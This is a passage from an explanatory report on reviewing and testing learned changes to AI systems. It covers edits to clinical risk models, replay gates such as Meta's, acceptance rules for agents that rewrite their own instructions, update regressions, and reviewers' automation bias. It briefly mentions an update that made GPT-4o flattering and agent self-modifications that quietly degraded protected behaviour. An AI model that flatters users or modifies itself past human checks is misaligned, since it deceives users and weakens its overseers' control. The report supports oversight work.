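They also smoothed out the jump in risk at age 86 and raised the risk for people over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. The second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, disproportionately women, and turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. Such a fall can't show that an edit is wrong, because the saved records contain the pattern that the edit is meant to remove. Developers face the same problem when they replay old cases to test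 a change.

A physician on the team also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would lower the fever. The physician flattened the dip so that a sick child with a temperature in that range wouldn't miss treatment. For fast breathing, the physician made the risk rise steadily but rejected a straight line because it would have erased a flat stretch at moderately fast rates, which are common in children with asthma who don't need sepsis treatment. The physician kept a sudden rise in risk at very high blood pressure, even though those readings were probably errors, preferring a false alarm to a missed case.

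Wang and colleagues then asked seven data scientists to try the tool for about an hour each on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. All seven already worked with this type of model, and the researchers gave them a list of suggested edits. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tool an average of 6.1 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment. The ratings are reasonable evidence that people with this experience can use the tool, but the study didn't test whether they would find a harmful pattern by themselves or correct it properly.

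The participants' disagreements are more useful for designing a review gate. The loan model gave lower scores to applicants with very little debt. Five of the seven participants thought this made sense, since such applicants may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway. One wanted a consistent relationship between debt and risk, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another participant was uncomfortable with raising the scores and would have asked finance experts first. A decision log that recorded only "edited" would not show that one person was correcting a prediction and the other was making a choice about fairness.

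The paper reports no results for patients. The team planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor how it performed.

### When the surprising link is right

The physicians removed several patterns because they could find no physiological reason for them. The lack of a known reason is weak evidence that a pattern is false. People who live past 100, for example, may really be better at surviving pneumonia. The edit is still defensible, because an unnecessary hospital stay usually does less harm than a missed case. But Wang and colleagues note that false alarms are the more dangerous mistake in prostate cancer screening. A habit of raising any risk that looks too low would hurt patients there.

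Rejecting a whole model also risks losing its benefits. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues estimated that following a neural network's recommendations would cut the share of pneumonia patients admitted to hospital from 59% to 43% and save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. The network would also have admitted 18 patients whom doctors had treated at home, three of whom died or became seriously ill. Three cases are very few, but they suggest that the network could detect some risks that doctors missed. The savings estimate assumes that the patients the network would send home would do as well there as they did in hospital, and the asthma case calls that assumption into question.

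Another surprising link involving lung disease led to a treatment. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals saw fewer patients with asthma than expected. *Clinical benefits of inhaled ciclesonide for hospitalized patients with COVID-19 infection* lists three possible reasons: their cells may have fewer of the receptors the virus uses to enter, long-term inflammation may have made their lungs more tolerant, or the steroids many of them inhale may protect them. An expert had good reason to doubt that the steroids were protective, because British patient records showed more hospital admissions and deaths among people prescribed them, according to *Inhaled budesonide for COVID-19 in people at high risk of complications*. But doctors prescribe these drugs to people with lung disease, so the records could have made a helpful drug look harmful.

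Researchers settled part of the question by giving an inhaled steroid, budesonide, to randomly chosen patients. *Corticosteroids in COVID-19* reports that in STOIC, a trial of 146 people, 1% of those who got the drug needed urgent medical evaluation, compared with 14% of those who got usual care. In the much larger PRINCIPLE trial, patients on the drug recovered about three days sooner, according to *Inhaled corticosteroids for the treatment of COVID-19*. Fewer of them went into hospital or died (6.8% against 8.8%), but the difference could be due to chance. Patients in both trials knew what they were taking, which may have influenced when they reported feeling better. Another inhaled steroid, ciclesonide, didn't speed up recovery in a trial described in *A Comprehensive Review on the Efficacy of Several Pharmacologic Agents*.

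The trials support only the narrower claim that budesonide probably speeds up recovery. They don't show that asthma protects anyone. Waiting for evidence about the link was better than accepting or rejecting it at first sight. The pneumonia rule was also informative, because it suggested that fast, intensive treatment works very well for people with asthma.

A rough calculation can help an expert decide how much to change their mind. Suppose they give a surprising link a 5% chance of being causal, which is odds of 1 to 19. A study then produces a result that is ten times as likely if the link is causal as if it isn't. The odds rise to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. A second, independent study of the same strength raises the odds to 100 to 19, or 84%. If the second study reanalyses the same records, the probability should stay near 34%, even if many models agree.

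Whether a probability of 84% is high enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If wrongly accepting the link does as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the reviewer can accept it. If wrongly accepting it does 30 times as much harm, the reviewer should wait until the probability is above 30/31, or about 97%.

For the asthma rule, the most persuasive evidence short of an experiment would come from hospitals that give asthma patients no special priority. If those patients still died less often than others of the same age with equally severe pneumonia, the doctors would need a different explanation. Reviewers should write down what result would change their minds before they see the evidence, because it is easy to think of a new objection afterwards.

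## Testing the changed system before the decision

Even a change that is true, well supported and limited to a sensible scope can make the system perform worse. Its effect depends on everything else the system has learned, so a reviewer can't fully predict it by reading the change. Somebody therefore needs to run the changed system on test cases before the decision.

### Sound changes that fail together

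Suppose a hospital's assistant learns to answer urgent questions in one sentence and to put warnings after the main answer. A reviewer could reasonably accept each lesson on its own, but together they remove the warnings from urgent answers. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which combined several changes that had looked good separately.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested combinations of very simple skills, such as moving the digits of a number one place to the left or swapping neighbouring digits. Each skill was a short block of learned numbers added to a language model's input. The shift turns 26647378 into 66473782, and the swap then turns that into 66747328. Models averaged between 88% and 100% correct, depending on the model and the task, when they applied two skills in separate steps, but never above 7.6% when they had to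 apply both at once.

The researchers then trained skills alongside each other so that they did work together. Median accuracy for a pair was 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on the other. When the researchers replaced one skill in the pair with another that did the same job, median accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every replacement scored at least 90% by itself. An acceptance test that ran each skill alone would have missed this drop. These were small models doing artificial tasks, so the drop may be smaller in real agents.

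Skills written as text can also make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise get right. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, compared agents with and without skill libraries on 486 office tasks. In 18 comparisons, the libraries corrected 553 wrong results but made 324 right ones wrong, and every library caused some errors. Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition, so some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance. They examined 81 of the new errors, all from questions about financial documents, and found that in 14 of them the agent had never opened a skill. They think the skills' short descriptions, which are always in the agent's instructions, were enough to change what it did.

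The number of skills can also affect performance. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, cites a case in which expanding helpful sets to 202 skills lowered the pass rate by 21 percentage points. A test should therefore include the candidate, everything the system has already accepted, and any other changes due to go live at the same time.

### Replay at Meta

*Replay* means running the old and new versions on the same saved cases and comparing the results. A *regression* is a case that the old version handled properly but the new one did not.

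*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses replay for an agent that investigates failures in the company's infrastructure, such as a service that suddenly rejects requests. The agent relies on written skills for individual checks, workflows that order the checks, and a graph that links past incidents to the services and kinds of failure involved. Updates change these materials but not the model's weights.

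After an incident, a program compares the agent's saved investigation with the cause that engineers established. It groups failures that keep recurring and proposes a change to whatever seems responsible. If the agent missed a check, for example, the program may add it to a skill, and if an old incident misled the agent, it may remove that incident from the graph. Each proposal then has to pass six gates:

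1. Artifact validation: a program checks that the file is well formed, that everything it refers to exists, and that it has an owner, a scope and a version.
2. Point-in-time replay: the old and new versions investigate the same past incidents, using what was known when each one happened.
3. Quality and regression: the new version must do better on the target cases without getting materially worse on other relevant ones. The measures include finding the right cause, supporting claims with evidence, and speed.
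4. Leakage control: neither version may see conclusions or discussions from after the incident.
5. Owner decision: the person responsible for the skill, workflow or other material reads the diff, the reasons for the change, the replay results and any regressions, then approves, revises or rejects it.
6. Release control: an approved change gets a new version number, and Meta monitors it and can disable it or restore the old version.

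What the agent can see must be restricted because an incident report usually contains the answer, and a new version that could read it would find the right cause without investigating. Meta therefore replays each incident with a copy of the graph from before it happened and the saved responses of the monitoring tools. The records also distinguish queries that found nothing from queries that failed, since a query that timed out is no evidence that a fault was absent.

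Replay can't reproduce live permissions, limits on the number of requests, or the timing of events across several services. It also can't supply data that nobody saved, which could be a particular problem for a new skill, since it may need data that the old version never requested.

Meta has run more than 100 cycles of this process, which proposed about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them, though that rate could reflect lenient owners as well as good proposals. Measured quality rose by 20% to 40% in skills that were updated and evaluated again.

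Ghosh and colleagues say these results do not show that updates improve future investigations. There have been few incidents since the changes, and they may differ from the earlier ones. To test for an improvement, Meta would have to compare the old and new versions on later incidents that were not used to propose or replay the change.

### An acceptance rule

Somebody also has to decide how large a regression must be before it counts as "material". Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a rule that makes this explicit. Score both versions from 0 to 1 on each ability, and let Δ be the new version's average minus the old version's. Accept the change only if:

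- Δₜ ≥ δₜ for at least one target ability t
- Δₚ ≥ −εₚ for every protected ability p
- every mandatory check passes

At least one thing the change is meant to improve must improve by δ or more, and nothing on the protected list may fall by more than ε. The change must also pass every mandatory check, such as those for access permissions and human approval, however large the improvement.

Suppose the hospital wants its assistant to answer questions about sedatives better, and sets δ at 0.05. It also sets ε at 0.01 to protect the assistant's warnings about dangerous drug combinations. A change that raises the sedative score by 0.20 but lowers the warning score by 0.02 fails, because the drop is larger than ε.

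The hospital has to choose these margins before it sees the results. Otherwise, people who like the change and see a loss of 0.02 can easily persuade themselves that a loss of 0.03 would have been acceptable.

The test must also use cases that nobody used to develop or choose the change. Suppose an agent tries 20 worthless changes, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A change that passed by luck would probably pass again on the same cases. The same problem arises when the agent revises a change after seeing why it failed, so the revised change needs new cases.

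Even fresh cases give only an estimate of Δ. Lonkar therefore subtracts an allowance for chance and applies the rule to what is left. For a single test with a 5% risk of error, the allowance is

√(2 ln 20 / n)

where n is the number of cases. With 400 cases it is about 0.12, so an observed improvement of 0.10 isn't enough to show that the system has improved at all. With 2,400 cases it is 0.05.

Protected abilities usually need more test cases because their margins are smaller. If the warning score stays the same in the test, the hospital would need about 60,000 cases to rule out a loss of more than 0.01 with this formula. The formula is very cautious because it assumes almost nothing about the scores. If each warning is either right or wrong, the hospital can use the 3/n shortcut instead, and 300 fresh cases without a regression are enough to meet the margin.

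Tests often show neither that a change is good enough nor that it does harm. The system then keeps the old version, but Lonkar recommends recording the result as inconclusive rather than as a rejection. Later reviewers can then see that the change needs more evidence and may not need a redesign.

The allowance for chance doesn't help if the scores are wrong. A language model often does the scoring, and it may rate the new version higher because of its style. Lonkar simulated an evaluator that overrated every candidate's improvement by 0.25, in 3,000 series of ten candidates, with about half of the candidates harmful. A gate that relied on this evaluator accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the series. Lonkar's full method also checks the evaluator against a trusted one for each candidate, and it accepted no harmful changes. However, with 5,000 cases for testing and 5,000 for checking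 the evaluator on each measure, it accepted only 53% to 76% of the good changes. Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent, and few review gates could collect that many cases.

A gate can also allow a slow decline if it always compares a candidate with the latest version. Ten updates that each lower an ability by 0.01 would all pass, but the total loss would be 0.10. Lonkar therefore compares protected abilities with a fixed earlier version. When the team replaces that version, it must test the new one against the old one and add any loss it tolerates to a running total.

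### Fixes that damage something else

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested a similar rule on agents that write their own instructions. When an agent did badly at a task, it wrote a new instruction meant to prevent a repeat. A separate program that the agent could not edit then decided whether to keep the instruction.

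The program replayed up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected sessions, in which at least some of the work had gone well. It kept the instruction only if the target measure rose by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no measure fell by 0.05 or more in any session.

Four models took part in 16 runs. The agents proposed 2,306 instructions, and the program kept 1,244. The program rejected 383 instructions based on replay. In 211 of these cases (55%), the instruction helped with the failure that had prompted it but damaged protected behaviour, so a gate that checked only whether the fix worked would have accepted it.

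The true share could be higher or lower. Two protected sessions are a very small sample, and the program did not search for sessions related to the instruction, so it probably missed a lot of damage. But an agent's results vary from run to run, and a chance fall of 0.05 on one measure was enough for a rejection. Tayebati and colleagues did not check how often a second replay would have led to the same decision.

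When the program couldn't replay a session, it kept the instruction if the failure became less common over the next three sessions. This test can't detect whether the instruction caused other problems. It was the only test available for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and the program rejected no instructions there.

The study also shows that changes that each pass the gate can become harmful as they accumulate. For five of the runs, the researchers tracked the agent's performance against that of an agent without the self-written instructions. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna worked on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve using several apps. It did 0.017 better than the unmodified agent in the first quarter of the run, but 0.016 worse in the last quarter. Over the same period, the average number of active instructions rose from 13 to 70, all of which had passed the gate.

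A second check, which replays stored sessions with all the accepted instructions together, did not catch this decline. It covered only sessions with recorded failures, and it looked for a fall of at least 0.05 in a single session, whereas the decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. A stored session may also fail to reproduce how an agent searches through a long list of instructions during live work. The researchers don't know whether performance declined because the instructions contradicted each other or because there were too many. Performance relative to the unmodified agent improved over time in three of the five runs, so accumulating instructions isn't always harmful.

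The agents with the gate scored higher than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. The researchers did not test a version that accepted every instruction immediately, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the gate. They report that the whole process cost 1.72 times as much as running the agents alone and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

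### Expert answers and changes that do nothing

Replay requires a reliable way to tell which version's result is better. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) used a fixed set of experts' judgements. AskALCF answers questions from people who use the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. A second program reads its logs, works out why an answer failed and chooses the team that should fix the problem. For example, if no document contains the answer, it notifies the people who write the documentation. Jiang and colleagues wanted to improve this second program's rules and prompts.

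Three scientists labelled past answers with the correct diagnosis, and a fourth settled their disagreements. This gave 150 usable cases, which the team froze. Before each test, a program confirmed that nobody had altered the labels. The team used 98 cases to develop changes and kept 52 for testing. It put all the cases from any one conversation in the same set. Before trying a change, the team wrote down which diagnoses it should alter and which it should leave alone.

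They ran 16 trials, four of which were baselines or controls. They accepted three of the other 12 changes and rejected nine. The program's agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 cases, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 test cases. The gain of five test cases is small, and only one expert had labeled about two thirds of the 150 cases. The team reports reversing one change after agreement on the evaluation cases fell, so those cases apparently influenced at least one decision.

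As one control, the team edited a prompt without changing its meaning and tested the edit twice on 171 answers. The diagnosis changed for nine answers the first time and 11 the second, and only two answers changed both times. If a real change alters ten diagnoses, that may therefore be only the usual variation. This control takes little effort, and a similar one could have shown how many of the 211 conflicts in Tayebati and colleagues' study were due to chance.

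Jiang and colleagues also tested a new prompt meant to stop the assistant from asking unnecessary questions, comparing it with a second run of the old prompt on 288 questions from users. With GPT-5.6, the assistant asked for clarification 37 times instead of 68, but failed to ask for necessary information 24 times instead of 17. With Claude Opus 4.8, clarifying questions fell from 128 to 101, and missed ones rose from four to nine. Counting only unnecessary questions would not have revealed the rise in missed ones, so a team that wants to reduce one error should also measure the opposite error. The team tested these repairs offline, and no new document written through the process has yet reached the live assistant.

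### Backward compatibility

A more accurate version of an AI system can still make its users' work worse if it makes mistakes where they have learned to trust it. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who finds a diagnosis program especially helpful for older patients. An update raises the program's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the program makes new mistakes with older patients, and the doctor doesn't know about them.

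Suppose the doctor sees 100 patients. From experience with the old version, the doctor accepts its diagnoses for older patients but checks all the others and corrects any mistakes. The split between the two groups is invented:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for 50 older patients | 50 | 48 |
| Correct for 50 younger patients | 45 | 50 |
| Program's accuracy | 95% | 98% |
| Correct after the doctor's checks | 100 | 98 |

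The old version made five mistakes, and the doctor caught them all. The new version makes only two, but they are in the group that the doctor no longer checks. Microsoft reports the same effect in an experiment where people worked with a simulated AI system on an assembly-line task. An update that made the system more accurate but introduced new kinds of mistakes lowered the team's performance.

An update is *backward compatible* if it still gets right what the old version got right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes tasks. They suggested adding a penalty during training:

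training loss = ordinary loss + λ × new errors

The new errors are mistakes on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how heavily they count. Raising λ makes the new version more compatible but eventually less accurate. On all three tasks, developers could gain some compatibility before accuracy fell much.

Later work has found the same kind of regression in language models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. The regression rate was 22.6% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.0. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 it was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another, so a result from one prompt may not hold for a different one. In code generation, *ReCatcher* (2025) found that merging a model with a general-purpose one caused regressions in correctness of up to 18%. *Mitigating Negative Flips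 via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that models that sort things into categories are most likely to make new mistakes when an update adds categories.

Predicting which answers will get worse would help developers. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to do this with small open models. In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 named the howler monkey. The new version's confidence was the best warning sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same answer often helped. No single sign worked for every task and update. Sheng and Lu suggest sending the riskiest questions back to the old version, which a developer can do only while both versions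 are running.

Users may be slow to notice a regression themselves. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people repeatedly saw an AI system's answer, learned whether it was right, and used a slider to estimate how accurate the system would be in future. They left their estimate unchanged after 67.3% of the answers. Some people may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider, and a person with a good estimate has little reason to change it after one answer.

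In everyday use, people often don't learn whether an answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied 128 students who got no such feedback. Their reliance on the assistant did not change with experience, whether it was helpful or not. Neither experiment involved an update, but *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that simply telling users about an update can help restore trust after failures.

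A change record should therefore list the kinds of cases that got worse in testing, even when the average improved. The doctor in Microsoft's example would need to know that the program now makes mistakes with older patients, because hearing only that accuracy had risen to 98% would encourage the doctor to trust it more.

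## How reviewers miss harmful changes, and what reduces the misses

Even with a complete change record and thorough tests, a person still has to notice that something is wrong. People are more likely to miss a harmful item when such items are rare, when a machine recommends accepting it, when an explanation makes it look reasonable, or when they have already approved many others. Researchers have measured all four effects and tried to reduce them.

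Most of the experiments come from radiology, software, or laboratory tasks in which people search pictures for letters or weapons. Only some of the studies of explanations and hidden behaviour asked people to judge what an AI system had learned, and none of those involved reviewing changes before they were accepted. The other results give good reason to expect similar mistakes in such reviews, but the miss rates may be quite different.

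### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of harmful items when those items are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people's miss rate in that task rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Later experiments have repeated the result many times. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most 10% of pictures contain one.

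The effect can be much larger for extremely rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference.

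Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones into a hospital's ordinary breast screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary screening, a higher share than in the single session.

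*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a similar difference. Radiologists read screening images from a collection with an unusually high share of cancers. They found markedly more of the cancers than the original screening had, but they also raised many more false alarms.

A rise in both hits and false alarms suggests that people have become more willing to report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that rarity mainly raises the amount of evidence people want before they report a target, and has little effect on their ability to tell one from a harmless item. At a review gate, someone who has accepted 200 sound links in a row might see that the passage supporting the next one is weak and accept it anyway.

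Lapses of attention may also cause reviewers to miss harmful changes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses in their experiment with 60 people to wandering thoughts. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when given the chance. A review tool could let reviewers correct hasty approvals by waiting a few minutes before putting them into effect.

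The effect could also be weaker at a review gate, or even reversed. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which the effect was strongest when people were told after every answer whether they were right. Each time they were told that "nothing there" was correct, they became more reluctant to report a target. When people instead sorted items into categories without feedback, and one category became rare, they began to count more borderline items as members of it. Reviewers of learned changes seldom find out whether an acceptance was right, and deciding whether a link is harmful resembles sorting at least as much as searching. They might therefore flag too many harmless changes.

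**Remedies that failed.** *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists many unsuccessful attempts to reduce the effect. In some, researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the picture they had not looked at. In others, they showed half the items at a time or made people wait before answering. Recording people on video helped them find more targets overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

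One change of instructions did eliminate the effect. Researchers asked people to pick the item in each picture that looked most like a target, without deciding whether it was one. But people then pick something in every picture, and the effect returned when researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the item really was a target. Reviewers of learned changes could pick the most suspicious change in each batch and then, unlike the people in these studies, run a replay or look for more evidence instead of judging it by eye again. Nobody in these studies tested that approach.

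**Making targets more common.** Becker and colleagues had more success by adding extra targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among a dozen similar shapes, and one picture in ten contained a T. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 pictures and, after each one, told the students whether it had contained a T. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. The extra pictures worked equally well in one block or scattered among the others. The students also spent about a quarter of a second longer on an ordinary picture before deciding it had no T.

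Further experiments found that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and did not depend on the feedback. When students looked for both T and O, the extra pictures helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. So planting known harmful changes among the real ones, which a team may also do to measure its miss rate, should help most with harms that resemble the planted ones. For example, planting misclassified drugs would probably not help reviewers notice a coding lesson that makes an agent refuse fewer harmful requests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also notes that an earlier version of the extra-picture method increased false alarms.

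Triage affects how common harmful changes are in a reviewer's queue. In the invented company from the section on triage, reviewers found 30 harmful changes among the 600 riskiest (5%) and none among 300 chosen at random. If they read the random sample separately, they may soon expect to find nothing in it, but the estimate of what triage missed depends on their reading it carefully. If the two groups were mixed, without telling reviewers which is which, at least 3% of the changes in the queue would be harmful. Mixing the groups follows from the experiments, but it is untested for learned changes.

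**A second reviewer.** Two people who each miss 40% of harmful changes would together miss only 16% if their mistakes were independent, but both may overlook the same changes because both expect harm to be rare. Becker and colleagues report that a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect in some experiments but not others. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screeners did not detect more cancers when known cases were inserted than when two people screened each image. A second reviewer may therefore be at least as useful as planted cases, where enough reviewers are available.

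Reading each of the 600 riskiest changes twice would take 1,200 readings a week, but the invented company's reviewers have time for only 900. They could give only some of these changes a second reading, and would have to give up part of the random sample to do it.

### Deferring to a machine's recommendation

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when there is evidence against it. It matters at a review gate because candidate changes often come with a confidence score, and sometimes with an automated verdict.

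Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale that runs from clearly normal to probable cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

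| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI system was simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to a real one.

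A smaller study with a commercial AI tool also measured how radiologists did without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten people read 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with the tool. The tool failed to mark 14 cancers, and the median share of these that readers found fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently with the tool.

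The tool's false alarms did much less damage. In the cases it wrongly marked as suspicious, readers recognised that the patient was healthy more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). They seem to have dismissed its wrong marks but been reassured when it marked nothing. A "no conflicts found" entry in a change record could reassure a reviewer in the same way, so it should list what the program searched for.

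False alarms can still mislead beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI wrongly marked scans, the share that inexperienced doctors rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced doctors stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings.

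Reviewers can make their own judgment before seeing the system's recommendation. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms first, then saw the AI's output and could change their answers. They changed ratings sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they felt, the usual reason was trust in the AI.

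Judging first therefore doesn't prevent deference, but it leaves a record of the reviewer's own opinion, so a team can later check whether people tend to change their minds for good reasons. It also makes more work for the reviewer. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier efforts to reduce over-reliance on AI have succeeded, but they have often lowered usability and user satisfaction.

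The review tool could show a learned change with its evidence and consequences, and reveal the confidence score only after the reviewer has recorded a verdict. The order of the queue can also reveal the score. In Plant Memory, for example, the facts with the lowest confidence come first, so a reviewer can guess that a fact near the end has a high score. Shuffling each batch would prevent this.

**An independent warning.** Besides hiding the machine's opinion, a review process can show reviewers an independent rating of it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious, deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each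 case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating, which the researchers calculated by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped.

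This result is consistent with the case for hiding a system's own confidence. NELL, for example, gave its false basketball rule a very high confidence score, so showing the score would have encouraged a reviewer to accept the rule. A rating from other models could still be low when the system is wrong. But a favorable rating could also make a reviewer more likely to accept a harmful change, and models trained on similar data may share a mistake.

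Dratsch proposed other remedies in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, including teaching people how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. The mammography experiment did not test these remedies.

Automation bias can also reduce the value of a second reviewer. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, pairs of radiologists who used AI support took 38% less time per examination than pairs without it and raised fewer false alarms, but they found 7% fewer of the cancers. Two reviewers who see the same recommendation may make the same mistake because of it. A second reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's verdict.

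### Explanations that create unwarranted trust

An explanation can help a reviewer find a bad association, but it can also make that association seem reasonable. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. They gave each person a model that predicted whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, and a tool that showed how the model used age, education and other characteristics. Some used a generalised additive model, the readable type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The others used SHAP, which estimates how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions of a less readable model.

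The researchers had built common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as a careless programmer might when filling in missing values. The model then learned that people aged exactly 38 were especially likely to earn a lot. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense.

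On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Participants' average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience tested whether they paid attention to what the charts showed. For about half of them, the researchers scrambled the labels so that the least important characteristics appeared the most important. These people had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they were about as likely as the others to say it was ready for use. Few people in either group mentioned anything suspicious. Overall, about two thirds gave the model a favourable rating for deployment.

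**Knowing what to look for.** In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The participants assessed models that identified dog breeds from photographs, then rated whether they would recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the models relied on an irrelevant mark that the researchers had added to the training pictures.

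The researchers warned some participants that a model might rely on irrelevant marks and told the others nothing. These are the median ratings for the flawed models:

| What participants saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Predictions, with the most influential pixels highlighted | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions, with the most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
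| Predictions, with the influence of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the flawed models but didn't lead people to reject them. A warning without an explanation didn't help either, because people couldn't check it. They rejected the flawed models only when they had both a specific suspicion and a method that tests one named concept at a time.

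Even that method struggled to detect that a model relied on a blurred background, including when the researchers tested for blur. The pixel-highlighting methods also had the opposite problem, sometimes highlighting a mark that the model did not use.

More recent work suggests that richer explanations can raise overall scores without making people better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw a separate recommendation for each type of input it had used, with written explanations. The second group used the advice appropriately in 66.9% of cases, compared with 61.8% for the first.

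That looks like progress, but the people with more information simply followed the advice more often:

| | Overall advice only | Separate recommendations and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |

The total rose only because most of the advice was right. From these figures, the richer display would do worse than the simple one if the advice were right less than about 47% of the time. Even if the advice were right more often than that, the richer display could do more harm if accepting wrong advice is much worse than rejecting good advice. A team testing a new format for its change records should therefore report the two types of error separately.

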